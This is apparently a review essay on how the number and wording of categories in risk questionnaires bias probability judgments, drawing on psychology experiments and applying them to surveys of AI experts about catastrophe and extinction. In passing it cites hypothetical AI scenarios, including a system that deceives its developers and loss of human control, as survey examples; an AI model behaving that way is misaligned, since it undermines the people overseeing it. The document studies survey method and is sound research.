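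The result on credibility weakens the idea that respondents assign less probability to the residual category because they treat the list as expert testimony. But it may not carry over well to AI. Drivers can check a diagram of car faults against their own experience of car trouble, while a respondent judging 24 kinds of AI risk, most of them outside their specialism, has more reason to defer to whoever compiled the list.

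Ambiguity is probably a larger problem for AI than for cars because AI categories overlap so much. If a form left out dangerous capabilities, experts would be right to count an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon under weapons, and the probability they assign to the residual category should not rise to include it. Anyone who repeated the car experiment with an AI taxonomy and used only the original calculation would therefore overstate the bias. To avoid this, they would also need to ask experts which category particular scenarios belong in, much as Russo and Kolzow did with causes of a fault.

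Relabelling a risk can mislead readers even when experts have not forgotten it. If experts count a gradual loss of control over institutions as overreliance, a funder will see a high figure for overreliance and may conclude that experts worry about people trusting chatbots too much. These two problems call for different research and safeguards.

### How knowledge changes the error

The mechanics' results left open whether expertise reduces pruning bias. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not move all of the omitted probability into "all other problems". This partial reduction is consistent with the milder reading of the mechanics' answers.

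Ofir then found that people who generated only a few causes gave "all other problems" a higher share than people who generated many. Producing many causes felt difficult, and people took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were uncommon. This contradicts the simplest version of the availability account, in which people give the residual too small a share because its vague label prompts few memories. If that were the whole explanation, having people produce more causes should increase the share.

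Two more experiments linked this reaction to how much people knew. People who knew relatively little were influenced by how easy recall felt, while people who knew more went by what they had recalled. For example, a mechanic who struggles to name a tenth unlisted fault can still weigh the nine real faults already named, whereas a novice would mostly notice the difficulty of naming more.

It is hard to say which of these an AI expert resembles. No AI researcher has experience of catastrophes comparable to a mechanic's years of working on failed cars, so some experts may judge catastrophic risks as Ofir's less knowledgeable participants did. This would lower their estimates most for broad routes to disaster. An expert who struggles to think of specific ways in which society might gradually lose control of its institutions could take that difficulty as evidence that the danger is small. Ofir's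 experiments did not concern AI, but the prediction is easy to test. Researchers could ask one group of AI experts for two unlisted dangers and another group for ten, then compare the shares they give to the residual. If the group that lists ten gives less, the experts are relying on ease of recall.

### Judging without a record

The car experiment did not use the true frequency of each fault, although garages could in principle supply it. The 46.8% that the students should have given to "all other problems" comes from the answers of other students, so it shows only that the two groups were inconsistent with each other.

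When shown the full tree, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery, while mechanics attributed 41%. Students shown the first short tree said 43%. If the mechanics were right, removing branches made the students' battery estimate nearly correct but their fuel system estimate worse, raising it from 19% to 31% when the mechanics put it at 10%. Without repair records or experienced mechanics for comparison, nobody could tell which estimate had improved.

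A United States surveillance system counts emergency room visits caused by accidents with household products. *Risk perception and precautionary intent for common consumer products* (Martin, 1989) describes experiments in which Brems used those counts. Brems asked people to list the ways each product could injure someone. They believed they had listed 80% of the possible accidents, but they had listed 40%. When shown the accidents they had missed, they more often said that they had failed to recall them than that they had never known of them, which supports the availability explanation.

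Thinking through the accidents did not improve their estimates, however. In one experiment, the correlation between estimated and recorded injuries was 0.78 for quick guesses, 0.72 for unhurried ones and 0.66 after people spent half an hour on accident scenarios. (A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the records.) In another, people drew their own fault trees, and the correlations fell from 0.75 to 0.70 to 0.64. Those differences were too small to rule out chance. But people were more confident after drawing the trees.

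Martin suspected that Brems's participants had stuck to their first answers, since the same people made every estimate. In Martin's experiment, separate groups did the different tasks, and some people received ready-made fault trees. The groups that worked with scenarios did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. Participants in these studies estimated how often each product hurts people, not how the injuries divide among causes, so the studies don't directly test pruning bias. But the results count against the idea that a fuller list improves estimates simply by reminding people of more possibilities.

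AI catastrophes are closer to the hazards that Slovic and colleagues discussed, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. These technologies are too new for anyone to judge their risks from experience, so analysts draw fault trees and use educated intuition to decide which branches to include. The paper describes cases in which experts overlooked a path to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. People had long recognized mining accidents as a hazard of coal power, but were slow to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems. The researchers chose these cases with hindsight, so the cases don't show how often such oversights happen. Still, failures that cross several branches at once and harms that build up slowly are hard to place on a fault tree, and some of the most worrying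 accounts of AI have both features.

The car experiment could be repeated with AI risks despite the lack of a record. One group of experts could assume that a catastrophe has occurred and has one main cause, then divide 100 points among all 24 subdomains and a residual. A comparable group could do the same with eight subdomains removed. The full-list group's answers would then give the correct residual for the short-list group, after an allowance for relabelling. This design cannot show how large the residual should be on the full list. Fischhoff and colleagues could test for neglect because they knew which branches they had cut, but some of the branches missing from a list of AI risks may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

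## Experiments in which the same event was described in more or less detail

Fischhoff and colleagues changed the branches of a car's fault tree, while other psychologists have changed only how fully a question describes the same event. Asking about each part of the event separately greatly inflated people's estimates, even those of physicians and of people who plan searches for lost hunters. Naming a few examples within a single question had smaller effects and sometimes lowered the estimates.

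### Rating each possibility on its own

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler report that people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Naming the parts of the alternative lowered the probability people gave to the event itself. Estimates for the parts together exceeded the estimate for the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as how many people in a large group die of a given cause.

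One objection is that asking about cancer suggests that cancer is likely. In an experiment designed to rule this out, people took the last digit of their own phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could take a digit of their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was certainly majoring in one of four subjects (economics, political science, psychology or sociology) and named one course the student had taken. Participants rated the probability of each major separately. All but 7 gave totals above 100%, even though the instructions explained that giving one major 35% meant giving the others 65% between them. Totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which suit all four majors,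 than when it was physics or French literature, a difference known as the enhancement effect.

### Physicians

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, looked for the same effects in doctors and medical students. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. The doctors knew she had only one condition, so their answers had to sum to 100%. Half divided the probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

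Doctors with the long form gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, while those with the short form gave "none of the above" only 50%. Most of the 19-point difference went to gastroenteritis, which doctors put at 31% on the short form and 16% on the long one. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that spot, so few doctors could have forgotten it. They probably gave it less weight when the form didn't name it.

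A pull toward an even split could also produce this result, but only if the number of lines had more weight (λ = 0.57) than the doctors' medical knowledge.

In another experiment, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but the averages sum to 164%. The physicians knew that colleagues were rating other outcomes, and doctors don't need to be reminded that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention rather than memory. All four averages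 were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, which suggests the estimates were too high as well as inconsistent.

An even split cannot easily explain this total. A physician who rates one outcome against its absence starts from 1/2, so for four outcomes the weighted-average formula gives a total of 1 + λ. A total of 164% therefore requires a λ of 0.64, which would put every outcome at 32% or more. But the physicians gave death in hospital 14%, which limits λ to 0.28 and the total to 128%. Allowing for chance, the true average total probably lies between 134% and 194%, still above that limit. Unless the pull toward 1/2 was much weaker for some outcomes than for others, the physicians must also have given extra weight to whichever outcome they were rating.

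The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Half of a group of 149 medical students estimated the farmer's chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half estimated his chance of dying there. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

Redelmeier and colleagues also found that a more detailed list can change what people decide to do. They described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a head scan, without requiring them to state a probability. One version described many diagnoses as possible, "including sinusitis", and the other also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. The longer list raised the share who would order a scan from 20% to 32%. A more detailed checklist of AI risks could similarly change what a safety team decides to do.

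### Planners searching for a lost hunter

Search-and-rescue planners, as part of their job, divide a search area into segments and assign each one a probability. They also assign some probability to the "rest of the world", a residual category covering everywhere outside the search area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, gave 32 trained planners a fictional case in which a deer hunter had gone missing in a forest in Nova Scotia. On average, they had each planned about 26 real searches.

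All the planners first estimated the chance that the hunter was inside the search area and the chance that he had left it. Half of them then rated five segments inside the area, while the other half rated five routes by which he could have left. Afterward everyone estimated the two overall chances again.

| Group | Hunter outside, first estimate | Hunter outside, second estimate | Whole that the group divided, first estimate | Sum of its five parts |
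|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated segments inside | 16% | 14% | 82% | 107% |
| Rated routes out | 19% | 22% | 19% | 72% |

The probabilities the planners gave to the separate routes out added up to almost four times the probability they had first given to the hunter being outside. But they then raised their overall estimate by only about three or four percentage points. They seem to have treated their answers about the parts as a separate exercise. For 25 of the 32 planners, the parts summed to more than the whole, but only 11 raised their estimate for the half of the map they had just examined.

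A pull toward 1/2 fits these sums better than it fits the physicians' answers. If the planners' first estimates reflected their real beliefs, a λ of about 0.15 would explain the total for the segments, and a λ of about 0.23 would explain the total for the routes. Such a pull inflates small probabilities most, so the estimates for the unlikely routes out grew by a much larger proportion than those for the segments.

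A difference of a few percentage points can matter in a search. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often occur because the person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to extend it. Suppose each sweep of the area has a 50% chance of finding a hunter if he is there. A planner who starts with a 22% chance that he is outside the area will think he is more likely outside than inside after two failed sweeps. A planner who starts with 14% will need three. Similarly, an AI company that underestimates the probability of unlisted dangers may spend too long checking for the listed ones after its tests find nothing.

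Hill proposed having planners consider the routes out first, but warned that they might then abandon the original area too early. The experiment can't show which order is better because the hunter was fictional and had no true location. The same planners also made both overall estimates, so some may have stuck to their first answer, as Martin suspected Brems's participants had done.

### When examples lower the estimate

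Naming examples within a single question does not reliably raise the probability people give. Hadjichristidis and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that Rottenstreich and Tversky, who favored support theory, had predicted an increase in three experiments and found it in two. In one of those two, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to a trial not ending in a guilty verdict. Some of them had probably not thought of hung juries.

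In their own experiment, 162 students in Britain and the United States gave lower estimates on average when a question included an unlikely example. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56% with a general label alone, 57% with a typical example added, such as tarantulas, and 45% with an unlikely one, such as horses. The averages come from only seven questions, so the size of the drop could be quite different for other topics.

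Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in their later experiments, with questions such as whether a businessman does business with a European country. They also confirmed that an atypical example can raise the estimate if the evidence for it is strong.

In three of their experiments on diversity, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that varied examples produced answers 5 or 6 percentage points higher than examples that resembled each other. The smallest of these experiments, with 86 people, also tested the general label without examples, and the average answer fell between the averages for the two sets of examples. A description with examples can therefore get a higher or lower answer than a short label, depending on the examples.

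The next experiment used a lottery, where the correct answer is obvious. A person held tickets 51 to 100 out of 100, and so had a 50% chance of winning. Participants thought a win more probable when the question mentioned tickets 57, 74 and 89 "or any other" of the person's tickets (an average of 3.98 on a six-point scale) than when it mentioned 70, 72 and 74 (3.68). Nobody could plausibly misunderstand which tickets counted, so at least here the effect did not come from an unclear category.

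Someone who writes an AI risk form could easily produce either effect by accident. A far-fetched example such as the paperclip machine may lower the estimate for "loss of control". Three variations on a rogue superintelligence may also get a lower estimate than three different scenarios, such as a rogue system, companies that hand over decisions one by one, and a military system that nobody can switch off. The pets experiment is weak evidence of how large these effects would be, since the participants were students judging everyday situations.

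Readers also differ in which scenarios they find far-fetched. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that their lists of cities might affect people outside Europe differently, because they may see other similarities among the cities. A safety researcher may regard an AI system that deceives its developers as a typical case of loss of control, while a labor economist may find the idea bizarre. If a survey used this scenario as an example, it could lower the economist's estimate of the likelihood of loss of control and leave the researcher's unchanged, so part of their disagreement would come from the example.

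Giving the strange scenario its own line could have the opposite effect, because of the pull toward an even split.

### Events, ranges and fault trees

Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports five studies of how people assign probabilities. In the first two, people leaned toward splitting probability evenly among the options they were given, whether those were separate events or ranges of a continuous quantity. Two more studies found that this bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, and the fifth found that leading decision analysts showed it too.

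Ranges are a useful test because, if dividing them changes people's answers, the change is hard to blame on memory or vague wording. Suppose a form asks when AI will first cause a major disaster and offers "before 2030", "2030 to 2040" and "after 2040 or never". Splitting the probability evenly among these answers gives the last one 33%. If the form divides each of the two earlier periods in two, an even split gives the last answer 20%, although it still covers the same outcomes.

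Fox and Clemen interpret pruning bias in the same way. The full car tree had seven branches. Four of these were "all other problems" and the three branches that the first short tree left out, so an even split would give them 57% of the total. The short tree combined these four into one of its four branches, which would get 25% under an even split. Their total should therefore fall even if the students forgot nothing.

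The car figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under the weighted-average formula, no category can get less than λ divided by the number of lines. The students gave mischief 5.1% on the seven-line tree, so λ was at most 0.36. With that λ on both trees, the total would fall by about 11 points, but it fell by 33, from 46.8% to 14.0%. Even with a larger λ on the short tree, the formula explains no more than about 13 points. For the mechanics, who gave mischief 2.5%, an equal λ on both trees explains at most 6 of 23 points. Forgetting, relabeling or a loss of support must account for most of the bias in that experiment. This is consistent with Fox and Clemen's claim that the older explanations are incomplete.

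In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event instead of a single figure. Their answers still depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

### The 2025 replication

Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that wording alone can change the starting point, as in the questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day. Their samples were small, with 353 people across the four studies that Ding and Feldman later repeated with 603 Americans recruited online. Ding and Feldman registered their methods before collecting data. They showed half of the participants wordings that suggest two outcomes and the other half wordings that suggest many.

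In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The last column gives the λ that would produce that difference under the weighted-average formula.

| Event | Even split (two outcomes / many) | Average answer (two outcomes / many) | Effect size in 2025 | Effect size in 2003 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the week's hottest day at a Chicago airport | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 0.25 | 0.55* | 0.15 |
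| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse scoring title | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 0.15 | 0.55* | 0.08 |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 0.08 | 0.55* | 0.04 |
| The week's warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

*One figure for the three questions combined, two of which named a different team or company in 2003.

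The effect clearly held for the airport, weekday and job questions. For lacrosse it held on a test comparing the ranking of the answers, but not on one comparing the averages. For IBM it held on neither test. Participants who got the IBM question first showed a difference, with averages of 22% and 14%, so earlier questions may have weakened the effect for everyone else. But this subgroup was small, and only the ranking test met the stricter standard that Ding and Feldman had set for this subgroup.

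Most of the effect sizes were about half the original ones or smaller. For the weekday question, however, the averages differed by 10 points, compared with 11 in 2003, so the effect size fell mainly because the new answers were more spread out.

Fox and Rottenstreich had also offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one company's stock rose more than any other in the index. In 2003, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two outcomes and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, 21% and 24% took it, which is no real difference. The original participants had a chance of being paid according to their choice, and the new ones did not. A reviewer suggests, in a comment published with Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, that choices may respond differently to wording than stated probabilities do. The medical students'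 scan decisions did change with the description, but they saw a list of named diseases, while the people offered the bet saw only a rearranged sentence.

The values of λ range from 0.04 to 0.47 for the same participants, so no single value can correct the answers to every question. The replication may also understate the effect of a printed list, because its participants had to infer the possibilities from the wording, whereas AI risk forms usually print them.

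People gave better answers to the airport question when the wording suggested many outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather should give Sunday a probability of about 14%, and the average answer was too high with both wordings.

### How much expertise helps

Expertise seems to help when a form merges several causes into a residual category. The students with the first short car tree gave the residual 30% of the probability it should have had, the mechanics gave it 49%, and the Stanford doctors gave "none of the above" 72%. But the doctors saw only two named diagnoses, so the list was obviously incomplete, and an even split over the three options would already give the residual a third of the total probability. Fox and Clemen's comparison of people with different amounts of knowledge is better evidence that knowledge reduces the error.

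There is little sign that experience helps when people rate each possibility separately. Among Hill's planners, the parts exceeded the whole by an average of 42 points for the more experienced half and 36 points for the less experienced half, a difference that could be due to chance. Hill also cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which 65% of physicians made this error when judging the possible causes of a patient's chest pain. Physicians often learn what was wrong with their patients, and planners usually learn where the lost person was. AI experts lack such feedback, so they have less chance to correct the error.

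The experiments with typical, strange and varied examples used students and members of the public. An AI expert might ignore a silly example or take it as a sign that the survey's author does not understand the subject.

The planners' second estimates suggest that experts who rate 24 AI risks one at a time could overestimate many of them and still hardly change their estimate of the overall likelihood of catastrophe. The experts would then look much more worried in a survey that covered only the separate risks than in one that covered only the total.

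## AI surveys that asked the same question in different forms

Literature searches found no experiment that randomly gave people coarser or finer lists of AI risks and compared their probability estimates. The nearest evidence comes from surveys whose designers varied the question wording, changed the answer format or sorted free-text replies into categories. Wording modestly changed AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, while the answer format had an enormous effect on the public's estimates.

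*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports an online experiment that used 24 scenarios and varied how much people read about a danger. Each participant read either a description of someone using an AI tool or the same description followed by an account of how the tool failed. Those who read only the description had to think of something that could go wrong and estimate how likely it was. This design can show whether people foresee a failure without help, but it provides little evidence about granularity. The experiment didn't divide risks into more or fewer categories, and people who thought of their own failure were judging a different event from the one in the longer text.

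A survey that uses a single list of risks can't show whether the list affected the answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that framing may have influenced their experts, but they all judged the same 24 categories, so there is no second version to compare.

### Extinction in three wordings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. By 2026, AI had advanced faster than many of the survey's forecasts, but the comparisons between question wordings remain useful because they don't depend on whether the forecasts were right.

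The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The table shows the answers to each version and to a separate question about the long-run impact of machines that outperform humans at every task.

| What the question asked about | People, 2022 | Mean | Median | People, 2023 | Mean | Median |
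|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, as one of five outcomes that sum to 100% | 559 | 14% | 5% | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

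If humanity goes extinct because it cannot control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. The second version therefore describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower or equal probability. Respondents gave it a higher one in both years. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it.

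Different people answered each version, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in their answers. The means in 2023 differed by 3.2 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the wording made no difference. The 4.8-point gap in 2022 came from much smaller groups and could by itself be due to chance, but it went in the same direction.

The medians exaggerate the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must belong to the version about control, since only that version had a median of 10%. If ten of its 661 respondents had answered 9% instead of 10%, its median would have dropped below 10%. Judging by the means, naming loss of control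 raised estimates by about a fifth rather than doubling them.

This result is consistent with support theory, which allows a general label to have less support than one of its parts. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" may think of engineered viruses, or of nothing in particular, while "human inability to control" AI supplies a mechanism. But the survey had no question about extinction from AI that humans do control, so nobody can add up the parts and compare the sum with the whole, as Koehler and colleagues did with college majors.

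Respondents may also have read the versions differently. Some may have thought the second one asked how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI, a question that could justify a higher answer. If one respondent in ten made this mistake and answered 50% instead of 16%, the mean would rise by 3.4 points, more than the whole effect in 2023. "Inability to control" is also close in meaning to "disempowerment", so the second version may have led more people to think of futures in which humanity survives without power.

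AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind. The group tested its questions by having people think aloud while they answered. That should catch common misunderstandings, but it might miss one that affects a tenth of respondents.

The mean for the version with a time limit was lower, as it should be, than the mean for the version without one, but the difference of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance.

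AI Impacts combines the three versions to argue that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. It reasons that a group that gives 5% to extinction within a century must give at least 5% to extinction at any time. This assumes that people's answers are coherent. By the same reasoning, the figure for all AI causes together should be at least 10%, because the figure for loss of control alone was 10%, but the median among people who answered the question about all causes directly was 5%.

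The question about long-run impact allows a rough comparison of answer forms. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They were told to assume that machines will at some point outperform humans, which should, if anything, raise the probability of disaster. Yet in 2023 the extremely bad outcome received a mean probability of 9.0%, compared with 16.2% when people judged extinction or disempowerment on its own.

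The even-split account predicts a gap in this direction, since people would start from 1/5 with five outcomes and from 1/2 with a single event. But a pull of equal strength on everyone does not fit these answers. Producing the gap would take a pull of λ = 0.24, and then nobody could answer less than 12% to the separate question, yet at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. The gap was also much smaller in 2022, when the means were 14% and 15.7%. A minority of people who say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea could have raised the mean for the separate question.

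Grace and colleagues also varied the number of examples within a question. They asked 1,329 researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Some saw a definition with four examples of such research, while others saw the same definition plus a fifth example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. This agrees with the small effects of added detail in the car experiment. But the evidence is limited because the question was about priorities rather than probabilities, and a fifth example may add little to four.

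The survey allows a better test, because a random half of the respondents rated how concerning eleven AI scenarios were, from false information to engineered viruses, before answering the extinction question at the end. Anyone with the raw answers could compare the two halves' extinction estimates. A difference would suggest that considering particular risks first changes people's overall estimate of catastrophe. The difference may be small, as it was for Hill's search planners.

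Some researchers object to the question in all its versions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part because many questions took the perspective of people who fear existential risk. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. It doesn't settle whether asking about extinction raises estimates, because comparing versions cannot reveal an influence they all share.

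### All tasks and all occupations

The gap was much larger for questions about timing. One group of 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do this for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gaps in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also more than sixty years.

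An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. One difference between the questions is that the one about occupations was unpacked. Before the group of 774 estimated a date for all occupations, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

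Support theory suggests how these examples could make the forecast date later. Even one exception among occupations rules out full automation by 2047, and someone who has just pictured a surgeon and an especially difficult job has possible exceptions in mind. The examples unpack the alternative to full automation, which should lower the judged probability of full automation by any given year, just as naming heart disease and cancer lowered the judged probability of an unnatural death.

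Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and mention the examples as one of several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. They may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question was only about when machines could do the work. A fair test of unpacking would be to ask two random groups the question about occupations and leave out the examples for one of them.

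The survey isolated the effect of the answer form. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the automation of all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first form and 34 in the second. Everyone gave three numbers about the same event, so the number of answers requested cannot explain the difference.

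### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the form of the answer had a far more extreme effect among members of the public. It had organized a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the risk of global catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. By the end, specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%.

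Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the follow-up with the public in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several hundred people recruited online gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight to ten examples of events with known low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

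The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the odds format. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the institute later removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest probability still shown. Karger suggests that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to convey that the risk is very low.

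Percentages can be just as ambiguous. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at around 15%.

This effect is separate from granularity, because both forms asked about the same events and neither divided extinction into causes. The list of examples supplied points of comparison, such as lightning, that are unrelated to how humanity might die out.

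On a long list of risks, however, the two effects could compound each other. Suppose an expert considers each of 24 catastrophes extremely unlikely and enters 1% for each, because that is the smallest whole percentage above zero. The entries sum to 24%, but they would sum to 12% if the same dangers were grouped into 12 lines. If the expert had answered 1 in 30 million on every line, the sum would be below one in a million on either list. Extra lines inflate the total when people are unwilling to write a number below some minimum, and a percentage scale can make that minimum fairly large. This would happen even if the expert felt no pull toward dividing probability evenly among the lines and had not forgotten any risks.

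We don't know whether AI experts would respond as the public did. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on specialists or superforecasters. AI Impacts doubts that the effect explains its own results, partly because someone who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. The public's answers weaken that argument, since their median was 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the odds format.

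A better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of very capable AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not. If seeing other examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, the researchers who had thought longest should have given the lowest ones. But people who were already worried may also have thought about it more, which would hide such a decline. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their respondents on some scale.

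The lower numbers may not be more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. The host guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so in this case the reference point made the estimate both higher and more accurate.

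### One open question and 51 codes

Researchers can avoid giving respondents a list by letting them answer in their own words, but someone then has to sort the answers. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% named existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy.

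That figure depends on how finely the team divided the answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, or codes, grouped under 35 broader ones. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes for all 3,718 answers and gave each answer up to three. "Existential risk" (3.4%) was a separate code from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%).

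Because one answer could have several codes, the published shares allow only a range for most combinations.

| Codes counted together | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Existential risk; alignment and control | 4.0% to 7.4% |
| The same two, plus advanced AI, safety and disempowerment | 4.0% to 12.0% |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use | nearly 25% |

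O'Donovan and colleagues got the last figure by combining those four codes to show how many researchers worry about what users do with AI. The four shares add up to 26.8%, so the codes overlapped little. If the five codes about advanced or uncontrolled AI overlapped to a similar degree, they would together cover about 11% of answers, slightly more than "malicious use", the largest single code.

Not all of those answers concern extinction. The example given for "alignment and control" is about people handing high-stakes decisions to AI without knowing whether its goals match theirs. The 3.4% is the right figure for how many researchers worry most about "rogue AI taking over, human extinction", the example given for "existential risk". But comparing worry about losing control of AI with worry about its misuse requires categories of similar breadth. Other subjects were split as well. Concentration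 of power, technology companies and the profit motive each have their own code, and together they could cover as much as 9.2%.

With this many codes, almost any single worry will look rare. The shares in the published list average 2.7%, and existential risk ranks sixteenth out of 50 named codes. Respondents never saw the codes, so the codes could not have biased their judgments. But readers may take a small share to mean that few experts care about a subject when the coders have split it across several codes.

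The same survey also included a list of harms on which respondents could tick as many as they liked. They ticked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime most often. When researchers answered in their own words, privacy was the main worry in 4.0% of answers, security in 1.2% and fraud in 0.9%, although some answers about cybercrime probably fell under "malicious use". The list may have reminded people of harms that they would not have mentioned unprompted. But a harm is also much more likely to be chosen when respondents can tick every one that applies than when they must name the worst, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Similarly, 86% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while misinformation was the main worry in only 8.8% of answers to the open question.

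O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to predict extinction, which they think hides how varied and uncertain opinions are. But the two surveys' results don't contradict each other, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. The two figures for the latter survey differ because 7.6% of the people invited started it, but the 4,260 in the final data make up only 4.3%. Because the samples were recruited so differently, nobody can attribute the contrast between the surveys to the form of the questions alone.

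### Experts who have not heard of the danger

If a question's wording works as a reminder or supplies new information, it should most affect the answers of people who know least about the dangers it refers to. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. Most of the experts invited had published at a major machine learning conference. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem (the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests) or had only heard the name.

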